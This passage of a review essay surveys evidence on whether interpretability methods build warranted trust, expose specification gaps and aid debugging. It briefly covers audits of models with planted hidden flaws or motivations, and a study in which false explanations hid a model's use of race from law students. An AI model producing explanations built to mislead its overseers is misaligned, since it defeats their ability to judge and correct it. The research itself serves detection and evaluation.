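# Does interpretability research build trust, reveal specification gaps and aid debugging? The empirical evidence

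## What interpretability is said to do, and how the claims can be tested

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. Engineers choose a model's structure and objective, but they don't write the rules it follows. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The finished model may be very accurate even though its makers cannot tell why it gave one answer rather than another. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) contrasts a language model's choice of one word over another with features of ordinary software, such as the tipping option in a food-delivery app, which exist because a programmer put them in.

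*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand. The word also refers to research on this ability, and many writers use "explainability" to mean the same thing. An explanation is whatever a method shows a person or an AI agent about a model, such as highlighted words, a readable rule or a paragraph of text. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without specifying what they meant. Lipton argued that anyone who offers an explanation should state what goal it serves and give evidence that it does so.

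### Kinds of method

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow them from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes one that predicts whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. It consists of three rules about age and number of past crimes, and it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in the US justice system that takes more than 130 factors as input. But Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

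Large language models have no known readable form, so researchers add explanations to the finished model. The most popular kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, such as words of a text or patches of an image. It records the model's output for each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For images, a saliency map displays feature attribution scores over the picture.

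An explanation by example shows the cases that the model represents as most similar to the current one, such as earlier tumours similar to one it has just classified as malignant. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the same application if their income had been somewhat higher.

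These additions are separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions using race, which would suggest that the first model predicts a person's re-arrest because the person is black. That explanation would be false, because the first model doesn't use race. A three-rule model doesn't have this problem because its rules are the computation.

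A third family of methods examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict one property of the input from the activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into a few active features from a very large learned set. People or AI systems then label the features in words. Amodei reports more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest stage and the one where the process loses reliability.

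*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural-language autoencoder, which does not use a set of features. One language model turns an activation into text, and another reconstructs the activation from that text. A close match between the original activation and the reconstruction counts as evidence for the text. The texts are easy to read but sometimes false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that they can mention details absent from the input.

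### Four claimed benefits

The oldest claim made for interpretability is that it builds trust. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations help people trust machine learning and use it effectively, if the explanations are faithful and intelligible. For example, a doctor who sees that a model's diagnosis is based on sneezing and headache can compare this with medical knowledge and accept or reject the diagnosis.

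Advocates also expect explanations to expose specification gaps, which are differences between what people wanted from a model and what they specified through its data, labels, objective or tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. They argue that when nobody can state the goal completely, explanations are one way to make the effects of what was left out visible.

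The claim about debugging is that interpretability helps developers find faults and trace their causes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a known case in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the answer in both the training and the validation data. The ID number was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They argue that accuracy figures would not reveal this problem, but a list of attributions would include the ID number. Amodei has a more ambitious goal, a "brain scan" for language models that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive, weaknesses in safeguards and much else. This was a forecast for five to ten years ahead, and Amodei heads Anthropic, a company that does interpretability research and hopes to gain commercially from it.

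The last claimed benefit is scientific understanding. Amodei notes that models now predict DNA and protein data well, but the patterns behind the predictions often give biologists no insight. He says interpretability can help people understand those patterns. Lipton is more guarded, because models learn associations that may stem from an unobserved cause. On this view, interpretability can at most suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

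Users also report these purposes. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 59 per cent cited understanding patterns in data, 59 per cent cited enhancing trust and 53 per cent cited debugging.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

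Of the four, trust is the easiest to measure badly. It is a person's stated confidence in a model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the person's decisions follow the model's output. The two can differ because someone may have little confidence in a system but have to use it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they took its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation.

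Neither quantity is good in itself. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance.

Even a score for appropriate reliance can rise when a person has not become better at judging when to follow the AI. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person follows it on 70 of them, chosen at random. On average, the person follows 56 right answers and overrules 6 wrong ones, which makes 62 appropriate decisions. If an explanation leads the same person to follow the AI on 90 questions, still chosen at random, the average score rises to 74, but the person also accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 14.

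Something similar may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But their effect on how often participants followed the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Participants overruled wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

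More trust is a benefit only if it is warranted. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when it is caused by the model's ability to do what people count on it to do. Trust caused by a polished interface is unwarranted, even when the model happens to be good. They propose testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. Warranted trust should rise or fall with the model's ability. On their account, an explanation that leads people to distrust a bad model has succeeded, but it would count as a failure in a study that treats only increased trust as success.

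### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In the most demanding kind, real people do real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researchers examine the diagnoses. A less demanding kind gives people a simplified task. Lay participants might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The least demanding kind involves no people and scores a proxy, such as how few features a model uses, on the assumption that fewer features are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this last kind most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, or while a method is still immature.

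Researchers rely heavily on tests that don't involve people. Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness and 11 per cent included a user study.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether a simplified task can stand in for the real one, using photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each plate exceeded a given threshold. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, and 62 per cent said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates. In the realistic task, 102 other people judged the fat content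 themselves. Of those who saw both kinds of explanation, 63 per cent preferred the lists of ingredients. A designer who had run only the simplified experiment would have chosen the explanation that users liked less in the realistic task.

### What evidence for a benefit needs

Explanations nearly always look sensible, so testing them requires cases where researchers already know the right answer. For debugging, researchers can plant a fault, meaning a defect or hidden behaviour, in a model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a concealed flaw and several other teams tried to find it.

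Controls can also supply a known answer. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers reset an image network's parameters to random values. A faithful saliency map should change completely. Many methods gave almost the same map as before, and the maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a model.

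Claims about specification gaps and scientific facts are harder to check against a known answer, because nobody had written down the missing part of the goal and the scientific fact is not yet known. They must be confirmed by evidence other than the explanation itself, such as the result of correcting the data and retraining the model, or a laboratory experiment.

Second, a test needs to compare performance on the same task with and without the explanation. The difference is the uplift. Several teams in Amodei's exercise found the flaw, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools, but we can't tell from that alone how they would have done without the tools. In a later Anthropic test that included this comparison, an auditor uncovered a model's planted motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with natural-language autoencoders, and in under 3 per cent without them.

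The comparison must also remove only the explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' realistic food task, people answered 46 per cent of questions correctly with no AI, 68 per cent with the AI's advice alone, and 74 per cent with advice and explanations. Without the middle group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points, although 22 of those came with the advice.

The explanation should then be compared with the simplest alternative that might do the same job. The simulated AI judged three quarters of the plates correctly, so a participant who accepted every answer without checking it would have scored 75 per cent, as well as the group with explanations did. Developers have other alternatives, such as prompting (changing the instructions a model receives) and fine-tuning (training it a little further). *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026)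 argues that interpretability methods should beat such standard baselines, and cites a benchmark on which both prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed them at steering a language model's behaviour.

Finally, the test has to measure an outcome such as better decisions, more faults found, or a prediction that an experiment confirms, rather than whether users like the explanation. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that many of the human evaluations they read amounted to asking participants whether the method seemed explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously bad explanation.

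The food experiment shows that people can give higher trust ratings to an AI whose mistakes they correct less often. Participants rated their trust at 3.68 out of 5 for the AI that listed ingredients and 3.44 for the one that showed similar plates. When the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the lists and 63 per cent with the similar plates. The team repeated its experiments and got the same main results, but the AI was simulated and judging the fat on a plate is a low-stakes task.

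## Why explanations might help: the theoretical arguments

Doshi-Velez and Kim note that some machine-learning systems, such as those that serve ads, sort postcodes or prevent aircraft collisions, work without explaining their outputs. People accept these systems either because a bad output does little harm or because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use. They argue that explanations become necessary when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, leaving a specification gap that further optimisation cannot close.

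Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because an omission from the problem statement produces an error of unknown size. When an estimate is uncertain, such as a missile's position or a prediction from a model trained on few examples, engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and take that into account.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations where this happens. Scientists want knowledge, which has no complete formal definition to optimise. Safety engineers cannot list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. A bank may want fair loan decisions but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode, or it may protect some groups and miss a bias that nobody thought of. A system may optimise a stand-in for the real goal, as the clinical system does with cholesterol control. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict without anyone knowing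 exactly how much of one must be given up to gain more of the other. This last situation fits the argument least well, since developers can measure both quantities and plot one against the other.

### A model that reads the scanner tag

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays, half of them from sick patients. One of the hospital's scanners leaves a small tag in the corner of each image. Because of how the hospital assigns patients to scanners, the tag appears on 95 per cent of sick patients' images and 5 per cent of healthy patients' images, in both the training and the test data. The model learns to use only the tag, predicting disease when the tag is present.

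In a test set of 1,000 images, 475 of the 500 sick patients have the tag and 475 of the 500 healthy patients don't, so the model scores 95 per cent by relying on the tag. At a hospital that uses no tags, it calls everyone healthy and misses every case of the disease. If half the patients there are sick, its accuracy is 50 per cent.

Now take a second model that examines the lungs and is right about 95 per cent of sick patients and 95 per cent of healthy ones at any hospital. On the first hospital's test set, it matches the tag reader in accuracy, false alarms and missed cases, so nobody could tell the two apart from these scores. More test images from the same hospital wouldn't help. They would only narrow the margin of sampling error, which for a score of 95 per cent is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.14 with 100,000. The tag reader's 45-point drop at the other hospital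 is far outside both margins.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) produced the same effect in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have distinguished them by shape, size or position. It learned to use position, did very well on similar images and dropped to chance accuracy once position no longer predicted the answer.

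An explanation could expose the tag reader, for example if a saliency map highlighted the corner of the image. New test data from a hospital without tags could also expose it, because its accuracy there would fall to 50 per cent. A developer could get the same result by painting over the tags in the existing test images, which would not change the lung reader's answers.

### From an explanation to a better model

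The saliency map helps only if it is faithful, the reader notices the highlighted corner, the reader knows that it is a fault, somebody can then fix the model, and no easier check has already found the problem. Whether each condition holds is an empirical question. If each of the first four held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 41 per cent of the time.

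Faithfulness alone is not enough, because an explanation can be accurate about one case and reveal nothing about the next. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the functions that fit the observed prediction and what a user already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. They call an explanation informative if the functions in this set that would also produce that explanation can label a random sample of other cases in fewer ways than the full set can. They prove that several popular methods fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients, the basis of many saliency maps, are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. These methods become informative for shallow trees and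 for functions with gentle slopes and little curvature.

The proofs cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues accept that the problem may matter less in debugging than in law or safety. In the X-ray example, a correct map of one image doesn't prove that the model uses the tag on other images, but it gives the developer a hypothesis to test.

The reader also has to notice that something is odd. A tag outside the lungs is easy to spot, but Geirhos and colleagues mention shortcuts that consist of fine patterns almost invisible to people. Even a visible highlight may reveal little. Rudin points out that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". If the shortcut in the X-rays were a processing artefact inside the lungs,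 the map could look like one from a sound diagnosis.

It can be hard to tell whether an odd feature is a fault. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that attribution methods give importance to features that have no relation to the answer. Suppose one sensor reads x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the quantity of interest and x₂ is interference recorded by a second sensor. The sum x₁ + x₂ recovers y exactly, so the best model gives both readings equal weight, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. In a medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this, and a doctor who sees age among the important features may wrongly reject the model. Likewise, a highlighted scanner tag could mean that the model treats the tag as a sign of illness, or that it uses the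 tag to correct for that scanner's brightness.

A correct diagnosis doesn't always lead to a fix. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models scored equally well on held-out data but behaved differently under more demanding tests. A developer who erases the tags and retrains may therefore get a model that relies on some other mark of the scanner.

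D'Amour and colleagues also describe three kinds of stress test, which are the main alternatives to explanations. The first splits existing test data into groups. In the X-ray example, this shows that the tag reader is wrong on all 50 images where the tag and the disease disagree. The test needs no new data, but somebody must already suspect the tag. The second edits the tag out of the images, which also requires someone to suspect it. The third tests the model at another hospital, which requires no suspicion but does need labelled images from there. The case for explanations is therefore strongest when nobody suspects the cue and no outside data are available.

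### Trust and verification

The argument about trust depends on a similar series of steps. For an explanation to help a doctor judge a model's diagnosis, it has to look different when the diagnosis is wrong. The doctor must notice the difference, adjust their confidence in the right direction and act on that adjusted confidence. The explanation should also help more than simply stating the model's confidence would.

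A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from any of this. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who has the data on a case, X, and the model's prediction, Ŷ, and who knows how likely each outcome is given any such information. Let R be the best expected score this person can reach. Adding an explanation Z changes nothing:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

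The explanation method takes only X and Ŷ, so Z cannot add information about the case beyond what they contain. Any benefit must come from helping real people make better use of information they already have.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer. Suppose an AI states that a maze has a way out. Checking this without help means solving the maze, but if the AI draws the path, a person can trace it in seconds. Most explanations don't make the answer this easy to check. If an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that praise the special effects, the user still has to read the rest to find out whether the review condemns the film. An AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one, so the user has to solve the problem again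 to check the answer.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both the people and the AI working alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three the AI's advice and confidence scores produced the gain without explanations. The results were already public, so this sorting illustrates the theory more than it tests it. An explanation may also let people confirm an answer but not rule it out. For example, an invalid path through a maze doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, have no answer that anyone can check at the time.

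On this account, faithfulness hardly matters for single decisions. A path through the maze proves that an exit exists, even if the AI found its answer in some other way. Fok and Weld limit the claim to decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging, where the aim is to examine the model itself.

Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Two loan applicants may be identical on paper and receive the same recommendation from the AI, but one repays and the other defaults. By that definition, a lender who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. They would instead ask whether people follow the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right.

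The opposing worry is that explanations persuade people regardless of content. This makes people more accurate if the AI is right more often than they are, and less accurate if it is right less often. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to please users may get plausible but misleading ones, and compares this to admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" while disguising discrimination. Both sides accept much of the same evidence. For example, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources reduced over-reliance.

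Language models make this worry more serious because they write fluent justifications for anything. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether these justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that raters judged correctly and incorrectly without the justification, so someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5 even if the model is nearly always right. In a small study, 19 students judged 83.6 per cent of mathematics answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the justification.

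The larger tests used language models as raters and tested models from 2024 and 2025. The most accurate of the tested models tended to have some of the lowest scores. Training on preferences between answers seemed to make errors harder to catch. For one small model, raters who saw the justification caught 71.7 per cent of the hardest wrong answers before this training and 60.2 per cent after it. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but checking them against other attempts at the same problem or against outside facts did, as we would expect from the verification argument.

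### Several goals under one name

Lipton doubts that there is a single argument for interpretability. Writers want it for trust, clues about causes, useful information, fair decisions, and assurance that a model will work under new conditions. For example, a pneumonia model rated asthma patients low-risk because they had received more aggressive treatment, so its ratings could be wrong if that treatment changed. Trust itself has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score should be enough without interpretability. It could also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on where the model makes its mistakes. Handing over control should not make results worse if the model fails only on cases that people also get wrong.

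Incompleteness is a partial reply, and Lipton makes a similar argument, tracing the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between formal objectives and real consequences. But a common origin doesn't determine what a good explanation would contain. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who asks whether a hiring model misuses race, a physician who asks whether a clinical model relies on medically irrelevant features, and a developer who asks which inputs to delete. They argue that no current method can answer all three questions. Evidence that an explanation helps the developer is therefore not evidence that it helps the regulator. Sometimes developers can write the missing goal into the objective, as Lipton suggests, and then nobody needs an explanation.

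### Models readable by design

Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by using models that people can read. Her central argument is that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user can't tell which.

This shows that an explanation must leave something out, but not that it must mislead. An accurate report that the X-ray model uses the scanner tag omits nearly everything else about the model, yet it is reason enough not to use the model. The result from Günther and colleagues supports Rudin more strongly, because it shows that common explanations are reliable only for functions that are already simple in some respect. But a function that is simple in one respect, such as having gentle slopes, can still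 be far too large for anyone to read.

Rudin disputes the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, calling it a myth for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites more mixed findings. In a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, opaque models were somewhat more accurate. A study of public-policy problems found no direct trade-off, but also no inherent advantage for readable models in how well people could explain them.

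Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, as with re-arrest or illness, many different models predict about equally well. Simple functions can closely approximate many complicated ones, so a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. The argument depends on noise, which is largely absent from tasks such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, and Rudin acknowledges that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks. Readable models also take more computation and expertise to build, but Rudin considers the extra effort justified when the stakes are high.

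Even a very simple model can mislead its reader. Lipton notes that a linear model may link vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age and weak immunity. Haufe and colleagues use the model x₁ + x₂ to show that nobody can interpret the weights correctly without knowing how the data arose.

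## Experiments on the trust of ordinary users

If readable models are worth the effort of building, people should make better decisions with them than with opaque ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, with help from a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

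### Readable models and apartment prices

In the first experiment, 252 of the 1,250 participants worked without a model. The rest saw a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. About half could see the model's weights, and the others saw only the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so the groups differed only in what the screen showed about the model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

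People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predicted prices. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one. They would have done better still by following the model more closely, because their final estimates were worse on average than its predictions.

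The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large error. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights had the cause of this error on their screens, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave the same results.

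In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This let the team calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate u₁ towards the model's prediction m when they settle on a final estimate u₂:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. People did not give measurably more weight to the readable two-feature model than to the opaque eight-feature one. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its prices for the odd apartments.

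Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment's details, and that people who had priced the apartment beforehand had already noticed its three bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who saw no warning, those who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price, as before, but the weights made no measurable difference among those who were warned. The warning may also have hinted that the price was wrong, so the result is consistent with the distraction explanation but does not confirm it.

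The weights did help the researchers, who used them to work out where the model would overprice bathrooms and designed the odd apartments accordingly. Readable weights may therefore be more useful for finding faults than for estimating prices.

### Right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions but the AI alone would have done better still. In one of them, people alone correctly classified 51.1 per cent of hotel reviews as honest or deceptive, the AI alone 87.0 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their score.

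Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to classify 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law-school questions. In pilot tests, people without help scored 87 per cent on the beer reviews, 85 on the book reviews and 67 on the law-school questions.

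After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either words that LIME had picked out or phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. For the law-school questions, it was a short written argument. People who judged reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they could not have done by copying the AI.

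In the main experiment, people working alone on beer reviews scored 82 per cent. When they saw the AI's answers and confidence, they scored 89 per cent, which was also higher than the AI's own score. Adding highlights for the AI's answer made no measurable difference, with a score of 88 per cent. In the other two tasks, adding explanations also failed to improve scores over showing the AI's answers and confidence alone.

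The averages combine two opposite effects for beer reviews and law-school questions. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5 per cent on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Most people could see those mistakes without help. They also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely less on the AI.

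Confidence was hard to beat because low confidence already marked most of the errors. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the case for the opposite answer whenever confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not measurably improve, since a person who doubts the AI's answer still has to work out the right one.

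### False and empty explanations

These results leave open whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. Few researchers had tested this by the end of the 2010s. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed 21 comparative studies and found only two that varied how faithful the explanations were.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied both the accuracy of a model and the faithfulness of its explanations. Of the 327 people recruited, 286 gave usable answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing the verdicts of one of three models, which were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the four words that mattered most to the model highlighted, some saw four random words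 highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. The first kind of highlight was faithful, since each model repeated its original verdict at least 97 per cent of the time when given only those four words.

Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire with 19 items. Their mean scores were:

| Model accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
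| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered more than explanations, and no explanation raised stated trust in any row. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), which covers large experiments with lay participants, also reports that trust depended on both the accuracy figure people read beforehand and the performance they then saw. In the tweet experiment, faithfulness mattered only for the model with 76 per cent accuracy, where random highlights lowered trust but faithful ones didn't. For the best model, both kinds lowered trust by the same amount. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even a faithful list of statistically useful words disappoints people because they expect human-like reasons.

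An explanation with no content can still raise trust if nothing about it looks wrong. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea from a study of people queuing at a library photocopier. When a stranger asked to go first with a few pages, 60 per cent agreed if the stranger gave no reason, 94 per cent if the stranger said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent if the stranger gave the empty reason of having to make copies.

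Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as a request for age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account", and ten saw real ones, which described the calculation and gave the system's certainty. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those with empty explanations and all ten with real ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

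This result is only suggestive, because each group had just ten people, all with a background in computing. Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation as a further baseline, since a study that compares a real explanation with none can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of being given a reason.

Other experiments found that poor explanations made people trust an AI less. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect the AI's reasoning. Fewer people followed the AI with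 these explanations than with none. Participants tended to prefer their own intuition, which may be easier to rely on for pop music than for other subjects.

A false explanation had its strongest effect in a test with law students, who knew more about the subject than the lay participants in the other studies. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 of them which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students rejected race and gender above all, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates.

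They also built three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that agreed with the model's predictions at least 97 per cent of the time. As in Rudin's re-arrest example, this works because other facts about a defendant correlate with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the point with an extreme case in which a forbidden feature x₂ always equals a permitted feature x₁. If the model predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, the explanation "it predicts 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0" matches every prediction but is false about which feature the model uses.

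Forty-one students took part in the next stage. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model's own rules, 9.1 per cent said yes, as did 10 per cent of those who saw an explanation that included race and gender. When the explanation left out race and gender, 70 per cent said yes, and 88 per cent did when it also mentioned jail time and missed court dates. The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

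The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference is very large. The result also favours faithful explanations, because the students who saw the real rules and rejected the model had reached warranted distrust by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues. But readers can't tell a faithful explanation from a false one by looking at it, and a false one can still agree with the model's predictions. When six other students could ask for different explanations, including how the model treated different races, only one of them trusted the model.

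### Explanations that make checking cheap

The best evidence that explanations can help people catch an AI's errors comes from a task whose answer is easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. They have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as long as doing the task themselves, which could explain many of the disappointing results.

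The five experiments, with 731 online workers, used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was a line through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Someone choosing exits at random would have accepted 25 per cent of the AI's wrong answers.

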